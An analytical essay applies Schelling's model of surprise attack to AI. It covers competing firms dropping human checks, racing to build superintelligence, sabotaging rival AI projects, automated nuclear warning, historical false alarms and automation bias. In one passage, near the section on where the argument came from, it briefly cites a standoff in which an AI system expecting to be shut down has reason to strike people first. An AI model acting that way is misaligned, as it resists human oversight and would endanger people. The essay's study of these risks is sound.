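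Cyber defence lacks the mutual fear in Schelling's model. A criminal who breaks into a company's network is not afraid that the company will attack first, and would not stop if the company promised not to attack. A company that automates its defences also does not make other companies less safe, whereas a country with an error-prone launch system endangers its neighbours. Only the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms remains, since software that acts on weaker evidence stops more intruders but also locks out more employees. A company loses less by waiting for an analyst if it keeps copies of its data offline and divides its network so that an intruder cannot reach all of it.

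The comparison is closer between governments. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks have already compromised it. A government that suspects this cannot be sure that its weapons will work after an attack, even if they are well hidden, so it has one of the motives for haste that Schelling described.

### Competing firms

Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will push firms to delegate to AI does not appear to depend on fear of attack. In a simple example, two firms, A and B, each earn 10 before paying 1 for people to check their software's decisions. A firm that drops the checks while its competitor keeps them works faster and takes customers worth 3 from the competitor. But any firm without checks also has to pay for its software's mistakes. The table shows A's profit for three possible costs of those mistakes.

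| A's decisions | B's decisions | Mistakes cost 0.5 | Mistakes cost 2 | Mistakes cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | Checked | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Unchecked | Checked | 12.5 | 11 | 8 |
| Checked | Unchecked | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Unchecked | Unchecked | 9.5 | 8 | 5 |

When mistakes cost 2, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Greed alone leads each firm to drop its checks, even if it is certain that the other will keep them, so each ends up with 8 instead of 9.

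When mistakes cost a firm only 0.5, both firms earn more when neither has checks than when both do, so they face no dilemma. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Customers or the public may still suffer, but the firms have no common interest in restraint. When mistakes cost 5, each firm keeps its checks whatever the other does. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma only when mistakes cost a firm more than the checks do (1) but less than the cost of the checks plus the value of the extra customers (4).

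The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have the same ambiguity. A player who develops AI unsafely against a safe opponent earns 2.4 in a round, and the opponent earns 0.6. Two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, so each round taken alone is a Deadlock.

The danger builds up round by round. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping a disaster in which a player would lose everything. Always being unsafe is therefore worse for the pair only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 per cent. The experiment's title also suggests that fear affects players who are behind, even though being unsafe gives a higher payoff in every round regardless of position.

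In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise by B to keep its checks would not restrain A, which would take B's customers. A regulator could require the checks, or a court could make firms pay for the harm they do to others. If these payments raised the cost of mistakes from 2 to more than 4, both firms would keep their checks without further supervision. Long contracts would help much as survivable weapons do. If customers worth only 0.5 could leave, instead of customers worth 3, a firm whose mistakes cost 2 would no longer gain by dropping its checks.

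*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies the prisoner's dilemma to labour markets and AI governance, gives a reason not to dismiss reassurance altogether. It cites a review of experiments in which Dawes concluded that people cooperate more when they understand the dilemma and have reason to believe others will not defect. Directors who answer to shareholders may be less trusting than laboratory volunteers. Rendall and colleagues also point out that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country but is much harder to apply between countries.

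### The race to build advanced AI

If countries race to build AI that is far more capable than people, they could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that such a race is too dangerous to be a prisoner's dilemma and is instead a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game.

Their conclusion depends on how likely disaster is and how much a country would gain by winning. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 to each country, a safe victory is worth 1.25 to the winner, and losing or suffering a disaster is worth 0. Racing against a country that holds back is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent. Above that, the race is an assurance game. If victory is worth 2, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Two governments that disagree only about the chance of disaster may therefore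 be playing different games, and a government that thinks disaster unlikely may race against one that would have held back.

Evidence about the danger can therefore achieve part of what reassurance would. If both governments come to believe that the chance of disaster is 30 per cent and value victory at 1.25, each has its own reason to stop as long as the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But each government would still need a way to check that the other had stopped, because being the only one to stop is the worst outcome short of disaster.

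In the AI case, speed reduces accuracy in the sense that a developer in a hurry does less testing. The closest equivalent to a survivable force is the ability to catch up. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China may expect never to face an overwhelming American lead, because it could quickly follow American advances by developing similar systems or stealing them. If the country that comes second is only a few months behind, neither country has to take great risks to come first.

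An American company that protects its models from theft also makes it harder for China to catch up, which may make Chinese leaders more afraid of losing the race. Schelling thought the United States should be glad if Soviet submarines were hard to find, because the Soviets would then have less fear of a surprise attack. The comparison is limited because a stolen model may reassure a government but may also help a criminal or a terrorist, which a hidden submarine would not.

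### Giving up control to make a threat believable

A government might also hand a decision to a machine to frighten an enemy. That idea comes from a different chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, on what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance", and it has little to do with speed.

A country's threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin that country. Saying only that it *may* start a war is no more believable, because the country admits it still has a choice, and the enemy can guess what it will choose. Schelling's solution was to put part of the outcome beyond anyone's control.

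Schelling imagined a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner tells the Soviet Union that the wheel will spin once a day, that each spin has a known chance of setting off total war, and that the box will keep running until the Soviet Union meets certain demands. The owner cannot stop the box, so the threat does not depend on Soviet leaders believing that the owner would choose war.

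The chance of disaster must be small because the box endangers both sides as soon as it is running, whereas an ordinary threat, however terrible, does no harm if the enemy gives in. Schelling's example is a 1 per cent risk of disaster each week, which comes to about 4 per cent over four weeks and about 41 per cent over a year. If the weekly risk were 50 per cent, the box could well destroy both countries in the first week, perhaps before the enemy had managed to comply.

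Schelling thought that a limited war could have the same effect as the box. Once troops are fighting, misunderstandings, panic or a false alarm may lead to a larger war that neither government wants. He described the brink of war as a curved slope where a person may slip and take the enemy along, rather than a cliff edge where one stands safely and decides whether to jump.

In the speed argument, a government wants its machine to act fast and only when an attack is real. The box can be slow, but the enemy has to know about it, and it works as a threat only because it may go off when nobody has attacked. Survivable weapons remove the reason for a hasty response but not the reason for this kind of threat, which they may even strengthen. If neither side can disarm the other, neither can plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, so a threat to let one happen by accident becomes more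 useful.

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* discusses both motives for automation. Payne expects pressure to automate if both sides can move faster than a human decision-maker, then imagines a "Universal Schelling Machine" that can escalate a conflict by itself. Switching it on with no way to intervene would frighten an enemy, who could not know what it would do. That advantage disappears if the enemy has switched on a similar machine, because neither machine feels fear and it is unclear when either would back down.

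*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson 2023) applies the black box to automated retaliation systems such as the Soviet Perimeter, and quotes Schelling's remark that the more automatic the mechanism is, the less incentive an enemy has to test its owner's intentions. But the remark is about a box that creates a risk of war every day until the enemy complies. A retaliation system should act only after an attack, so if it works as intended it leaves nothing to chance. It is closer to another of Schelling's examples, retold by Payne, of a driver playing chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. Automated retaliation resembles the black box only in that a fault, such as a sensor falsely reporting an attack, could start a war.

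Johnson concludes that the danger of accidental war outweighs any bargaining advantage. A government may still pose the threat without intending to. Schelling observed that when both sides put their forces on alert in a crisis, they raise the risk of accidental war, which may deter an aggressor even if the alert had another purpose. Similarly, a country that automates purely for speed may make its rivals more cautious. Those rivals cannot easily tell whether it automated for speed or for bargaining advantage.

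### Sabotaging a rival before it gets ahead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe another kind of haste in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it fears the rival is about to achieve superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state might begin with cyberattacks, then bomb the data centres if these failed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

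Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call such sabotage preemption. Strategists would usually call it preventive, because the saboteur fears what a stronger rival could do later. In Schelling's matrix, A holds back if it is certain that B will hold back, but in the AI case A may strike even if B has no plan to attack anyone. This is because B's promises today will be hard to enforce once B is far stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russia.

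Survivability also has the opposite effect in the AI argument. Schelling wanted both sides to protect their retaliatory weapons, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues advise states against hardening their AI data centres. A protected missile submarine reassures a rival if its main use is to retaliate, but a protected AI project may one day be able to disarm the rival, so the rival has a reason to attack before the protection is finished. The advice does have a precedent in Schelling's suggestion that a side may benefit by visibly giving up its power to surprise.

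Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and puts a probability on each, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If both are true, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60 per cent).

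Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in judgment. Raising each probability by ten points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15.

Delaney's doubts concern the politics as much as the technology. China might fear that an attack on American soil would lead to nuclear war, or might see no clear moment to act, because American companies can increase their computing power gradually. The United States might also move its training underground or spread it over many sites. But Delaney also points out that China could escalate in steps, starting with cyberattacks, and that this would show where its limits were. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone must do to be shot down, but the uncertainty probably restrains Russia.

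Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise the more basic objection that a country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or carries on and suffers sabotage, so the threat of sabotage adds little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a determined country away from the most dangerous methods, such as letting AI systems design their successors without people, and can force it to spend money on protection. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but a weaker case for calling it deterrence, which is supposed to make the attack unnecessary.

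Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would risk a nuclear war over something they may regard as science fiction, but think they might if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. To remedy this, each country would need a way to confirm that the other was not about to pull ahead. Neither faster machines in the launch system nor evidence that the rival meant no harm would help with that.

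### Where writers on AI got the argument

Some writers on military AI took their ideas directly from Schelling. Payne calls him the "greatest of the nuclear strategists" and adapts the title of *Arms and Influence*. Johnson also discusses him at length. But both are mainly interested in the threat that leaves something to chance. Johnson mentions the reciprocal fear of surprise attack only briefly, to illustrate a psychological spiral of fear that Schelling's matrix did not produce.

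Writers on the race between countries more often cite the political scientist Robert Jervis. *The Manhattan Trap* cites his 1978 article when defining the trust dilemma, and Roussel and colleagues list the same article among their sources. *The Tragedy of Productivity* also uses it, and traces the term "security dilemma" to a 1950 work by Herz. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. Herz's work and the prisoner's dilemma both came eight years before Schelling's paper. These writers could have reached their conclusions if Schelling had never written about surprise attack.

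Hendrycks and colleagues list Herman Kahn among their sources but not Schelling. Hendrycks's argument about firms comes from evolution and needs neither of them.

Rendall and colleagues come very close to Schelling's argument without citing him. They write that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". They cite a book by Johnson for this, so the idea may have reached them second-hand. They also describe a possible standoff in which people fear that an AI system will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Both may have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. This has the same structure as Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar, but they cite recent works on AI for it.

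Schelling's paper is one of several historical sources of the AI argument. The two arguments are most similar in structure when applied to nuclear warning, where the pressure to delegate decisions to machines arises because weapons are vulnerable to attack, and protecting the weapons would relieve it. The part of Schelling's chapter that fits this case is his model of warning errors, which neither Payne nor Johnson uses.

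## Whether machines make a false alarm more or less dangerous

In Schelling's model of warning errors, a government can recognise more real attacks with the same equipment only by accepting more false alarms. Supporters of AI in early warning think it can improve the equipment, because software can compare data from more sensors than a room of officers can and detect implausible signals sooner. Critics think AI will mostly deliver doubtful answers faster, to people who have become less inclined to question them. Each side can cite past false alarms as evidence.

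### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the same warning appeared at the bomber and missile command, the Pentagon and an alternate command centre, so it did not look like a local fault. It also matched the pattern expected of an attack meant to destroy command centres, bombers and missile silos. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went on heightened alert. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. After eight minutes NORAD concluded that there was no attack.

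Newspapers blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The satellites and radars had detected no launches, which exposed the alarm as false.

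Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor readings would also have mistaken the false alarm for an attack, but that depends on where it got the readings. If it relied on NORAD's processed data, which looked exactly like a real attack, an automatic response would have followed within seconds. But the satellites and radars themselves were detecting no missiles, so a program connected directly to them might have rejected the alarm well before the eight minutes were up.

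The second alarm was much less convincing. Hart and Goldwater investigated it for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at the bomber and missile command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles. The incident lasted about thirty minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter.

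The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. To keep its lines open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong because they had no display of what they were sending. Officers at the command posts realised within minutes that the data were false, because no sensor had detected a missile and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts.

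This was probably the alarm that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes, Robert Gates writes that an aide called Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The archive's 2012 account puts this in November 1979, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. But Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour of the call and a fault that printed 2s.

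The duty officer at the bomber and missile command had standing instructions to alert the aircraft at any sign of an attack, and so reacted much as a machine would have. The Air Force afterwards changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. Software could make this comparison faster than a tired officer and at least as well.

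But software can also fail to recognise a false alarm. After 3 June, NORAD modified its program to recognise the fault if it recurred. It recurred on 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the modified program did not immediately identify it. Some bomber crews started their engines again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the response was otherwise smaller, and the president's airborne command post stayed where it was.

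The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensors. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system signalled the launch of one American missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off its heat detectors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning centre, doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. He reported a malfunction, though he later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

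The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates Petrov's role when it says that only his doubts stopped a Soviet launch. Petrov controlled no missiles, and his superiors would still have had to persuade the country's leaders to fire. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, the leaders might have waited anyway. But a system that passed the satellites' report straight to them would have given them a few minutes to decide and no reason to doubt the report. Petrov's objection about the five missiles came from his idea of how a war would begin. An engineer could have programmed that idea into the system, but would have had to think of it beforehand.

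In the fourth case, the sensors correctly detected a rocket launch. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews it resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the crews never received the notice. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, officers tracking the rocket saw that it was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch.

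Faster software could have helped in 1995 by calculating the rocket's path sooner, and a database of announced launches could have prevented the alarm. A system that fired as soon as it classified a rocket as a submarine-launched missile would have been far more dangerous than the officers were.

In all four cases, the danger would have come from a system that acted before anything had exploded. A system like the Soviet Perimeter, which was supposed to wait for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, would have done nothing in any of them. Automated retaliation doesn't have to be quick, although a slow automatic system could still fail for other reasons.

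Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the false information correctly. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter to expect more false alarms but to trust the "human safeguards". Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that the same alarms could have had worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Journalists asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces going on alert and reacted. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

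The four cases are good evidence that people can stop a false alarm, but they don't show whether people would recognise a real attack. The task was also easier than it may seem, because there was never an attack. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have recognised a real attack if it had begun while they were still hunting for the source of the false data.

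### When people trust the machine

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want to keep a human in the loop presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. Experiments on automation bias suggest that many people would not behave as Petrov did.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had only the gauges, while others also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told this second group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

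When an automated aid failed to mention a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted gauges that were correct, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases. In nuclear warning, the first kind of mistake would mean missing an attack, and the second would mean believing in one that was not happening.

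In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how this tendency varies with knowledge of AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. The order differs from Horowitz's three periods, which begin with overconfidence, but both suggest that a short introduction to a new system could leave officers more likely to trust it too much than no introduction would.

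Neither study used missile-warning officers, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Officers who deal with false signals every week may be much harder to fool. In June 1980, American officers were suspicious within minutes, partly because they could compare the computer's message with the sensor data.

In 2026 a group of American officers nearly acted on an AI system's mistake without making any such comparison. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN in September. An intelligence report that spring, during the war with Iran, had told the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what CNN learned from four people familiar with the episode:

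- An analyst working for Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
- The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo.
- The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
- Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board.
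- Officials took a closer look at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One of its sources said that the episode "almost started a war", but this is a guess about how China would have responded to a boarding. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Schuler attributes it to the chatbot. Three Democratic senators asked for independent investigations, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released did not independently establish the reported failures.

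Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without asking where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see what that assessment depends on.

The case is a poor example of machines acting too fast for people to keep up, because no missile was on its way and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had only minutes to decide. The problem was that readers received a report in a familiar format, with no sign that a chatbot had supplied its main finding. Going back to the original intelligence worked as a check, but the human check the senators demanded would not help much if the person checking saw only the finished report.

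Software can make some of these checks itself. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data probably caused the strike, and that questions remain about the role of Maven, the military's AI command system. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

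### Rare attacks and common mistakes

Even a very accurate system will raise mostly false alarms if the event it is built to detect almost never happens. The American Patriot air defence system showed this in Iraq in 2003.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

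On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot radars had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the threat was real, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed these incidents in 2005. Coalition aircraft had made 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many more friendly flights than missiles, even a tiny error rate could kill friendly pilots. The board wanted operators to have more control over a system they had learned to trust. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of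 AI* reports that a US Navy ship made the same kind of mistake in December 2024, when it shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as a Houthi missile. Both pilots ejected.

Nuclear attacks are much rarer than Iraqi missiles, but signals that might be attacks are common. Forest fires, satellites falling out of orbit and missile tests can all resemble a nuclear attack. By Hart and Goldwater's count, American command posts had to confer about a possible threat to North America 78 times in 1979 and another 69 times in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in those eighteen months went to the next stage, which involved more senior officers, and none reached the stage that involves the president.

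Suppose that 100 such signals arrive every year, that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years, and that a program checks each signal. It detects 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms only 1 per cent of the other signals. In 1,000 years it will confirm about 1,000 false signals and, almost certainly, the one real attack. So when the program reports an attack, there is about a one in 1,000 chance that the attack is real, even though the program is 99 per cent accurate. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, the program would have to wrongly confirm fewer than one in 100,000 false signals.

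The answer changes if an attack is already likely. In a tense week, a government might put the chance of attack at one in ten. If two suspicious signals arrive that week, the same program has only about a 2 per cent chance of wrongly confirming one, so an alarm is about 85 per cent likely to be real. But if the government has misjudged its enemy, and the true chance of attack that week is one in 1,000, the alarm is only about 5 per cent likely to be real. The software cannot determine which estimate is right. When Petrov's alarm came, Soviet leaders believed the United States might be preparing the means for a first strike, according to the declassified American report that The World describes. They could have found a false alarm convincing because they were already afraid.

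Engineers would also struggle to show that a program had reached the necessary accuracy. To be 95 per cent sure that it confirms fewer than one false signal in 100,000, they would have to test it on about 300,000 false signals without a mistake. At 100 signals a year, that would take 3,000 years. They could not measure the share of real attacks that it recognises, because there are no real nuclear attacks to test it on. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every time so far, so a high score on past data would prove very little.

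Machine learning can still be useful for narrower tasks. Space launches, missile tests and recent wars have produced plenty of data on what a rocket looks like as it takes off. But there is no data on rockets that begin a nuclear war, and a program trained on simulated attacks learns what its designers expect an attack to look like. It might miss a real attack that looked different. It would also be very good at recognising the designers' simulations, so it might have mistaken the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 for a real one.

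### Combining sensors

The best argument for using machines in early warning is that they can combine evidence from sensors that make different mistakes. Since the 1970s American officers have looked for both the heat of a rocket engine, which satellites detect, and the rocket itself, which radar detects. Sunlit clouds can trigger a false alarm in a heat sensor but not in a radar. In 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, a mistake that a heat-detecting satellite would not have made.

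If the sensors' mistakes are independent, combining sensors makes an alarm far more likely to be real. The table continues the example of 100 suspicious signals a year and one attack in 1,000 years. Each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of other signals, and the system raises an alarm only if all its sensors agree.

| Sensors that must agree | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
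|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 10 | 9% |
| Three | 0.1 | 91% |
| Three, if one signal in 1,000 fools them all | 100 | 1% |

With three independent sensors, an alarm is probably true, and the system still recognises 97 per cent of attacks. But the last row shows that alarms become much less reliable if the sensors share a weakness. Even a weakness that affects only one signal in 1,000 causes nearly all the false alarms, and adding more sensors would not help. The weakness might be a computer that handles data from every sensor, an intruder who can insert false data into the network, or an AI model that interprets all the data and has learned to make the same mistake with each kind.

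The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 both began in equipment that processed or transmitted the sensors' data. NORAD dealt with them through fairly simple changes. It built a separate site for testing software, so that simulations would not run on the live computers. It also added automatic checks that outgoing messages matched the data that went into them, and changed the routine message so that it no longer looked like an attack report with zeros in it. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, judged in 1981 that these changes should prevent the same errors. The changes relied heavily on software, but none of that software had to judge whether the Soviet Union was attacking.

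GAO's testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, given a few years later, reported that false alarms were still occurring and that the system still used incompatible computers. Slow purchasing was part of the problem. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD's computer system was conceived in 1968 but began operating only in 1979, and an upgrade normally took five to seven years. This supports modernising the equipment, since old computers cause false alarms too. It also suggests that a military could still be using a faulty AI model long after its makers had found and corrected the faults.

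Combining sensors takes time as well. Satellites detect a missile soon after launch, but radars cannot detect it until it comes over the horizon, which takes several minutes longer for a land-based missile. Petrov's superiors would have had to wait for the radar evidence. Software can speed up the analysis once the data arrive, but it cannot shorten that wait. AI makes a false alarm less dangerous if a government uses the time saved to wait for the radar data. A government that uses AI to act on the satellite report alone gives up the second sensor, which is the main source of the extra accuracy.

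The American nuclear command already uses AI to analyse data, but in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. They give cybersecurity for the nuclear command system as an example of continuing progress. That is a sensible place to begin, because false data inside the warning network caused the 1979 alarm.

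A fairly safe first role for software in early warning would be to cast doubt on an alarm but not to confirm one. It could flag that the radars show nothing, that Norway has announced a launch, or that two command posts are receiving different numbers. Its mistakes would delay a response to a real attack instead of starting a war. A country with missiles hidden at sea could accept that delay, but one that depends on exposed silos might lose them before it responded.

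## Whether fear has made states strike early or give up control

Schelling worked out when frightened governments would have reason to attack, and writers on AI explain why hurried governments might let machines decide. The wars since 1815 give some evidence of how often states have attacked early out of fear. Evidence of how often they have given up control comes mainly from the Cold War, when both superpowers prepared to retaliate without their leaders, and from weapons that defend ships.

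### Three preemptive wars

Dan Reiter, who later wrote about leaders' reluctance to bind themselves, examined preemption in a 1995 article, "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth". He counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker started it mainly because it expected an attack on itself very soon. This excludes wars of conquest and preventive wars. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, Reiter found only three preemptive wars since 1815:

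- the First World War in 1914;
- China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950;
- Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War.

The 1967 war comes closest to Schelling's problem. Aircraft parked on open airfields gave a large advantage to whichever side struck first, and Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours. Historians still dispute whether Egypt intended to attack. In 1950, by contrast, Chinese leaders had weeks to watch American-led forces advance towards their border.

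In 1914 German generals planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilising, so any delay after Russia began put the plan at risk. Officers across Europe felt pressure to strike first because they believed that attackers had the advantage, although barbed wire and machine guns in fact favoured defenders. But German leaders also expected Russia to grow stronger, which gave them a preventive motive for war, and RAND notes an argument that the great powers were mostly keeping their promises to allies. If so, only two wars remain on Reiter's list of preemptive wars.

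Reiter's explanation is that governments know a crisis can push them into a war they do not want and use diplomacy to avoid it. Countries that really are planning an attack also try to hide it, so their victims seldom get the chance to strike first.

A government that has the chance to strike first may still decline. On 6 October 1973 Israeli leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused to strike first, largely because she feared losing American help. Israel suffered heavy losses before it stopped the attack. RAND treats this as a case in which political drawbacks outweighed a considerable military advantage.

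The two Israeli decisions also fit Schelling's account of vulnerability. In 1967 Egyptian forces were massing on Israel's border. By 1973 Israel held the Sinai peninsula, so an Egyptian army had to cross a wide desert before reaching Israel itself, and Israel could more safely absorb a first strike. The comparison is only suggestive, because Israeli leaders in 1973 were also overconfident and more dependent on the United States.

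### What a count of wars misses

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera replied that there have been more preemptive wars than Reiter counts, and that the few on record were devastating. The rarity of such wars is not very reassuring if the next one could be nuclear.

The count also depends on judgments about motive. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Council, attackers always describe their wars as preemptive or preventive, while victims always call them aggression. Including preventive wars raises the total sharply, to between 19 and 33 per cent of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, depending on how strictly one classifies them.

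A more serious problem is that a list of wars leaves out the crises that ended peacefully, so Reiter's count can't show how often leaders gave in to pressure to preempt. If they have been under strong pressure ten times since 1815, three wars would mean that they gave in nearly a third of the time, but if they have been under such pressure 300 times, they gave in once in a hundred.

First-strike advantages may also help cause wars that nobody would classify as preemptive. Suppose two countries are dividing territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 20. Fighting is worth 30 to each (50 − 20), so both would accept any division that gives each at least 30. If striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning to 60 per cent, attacking is worth 40, and each country now needs at least 40 to keep the peace. The range of shares that both would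 accept shrinks from 30–70 to 40–60, and it disappears if striking first raises the chance of winning above 70 per cent.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a page from an online course, uses a bargaining model to argue that preemptive wars should be rare, because first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to rule out any bargain. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of bargains both sides would accept, which leaves less room for error when a government misjudges its rival. Van Evera argues that conditions favouring attackers can also lead to war by making governments more secretive, less willing to negotiate and more likely to try to seize territory before anyone can object.

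RAND's study includes decisions not to attack, which partly avoids the problem of counting only wars. In four of its twelve cases since 1945, the United States or Israel considered striking first but held back. Three of these four concerned Soviet or Chinese nuclear weapons, including the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The eight attacks that went ahead were all against enemies that could not reply with nuclear weapons. RAND warns against calculating rates from these cases, because it chose them for their relevance to American policy.

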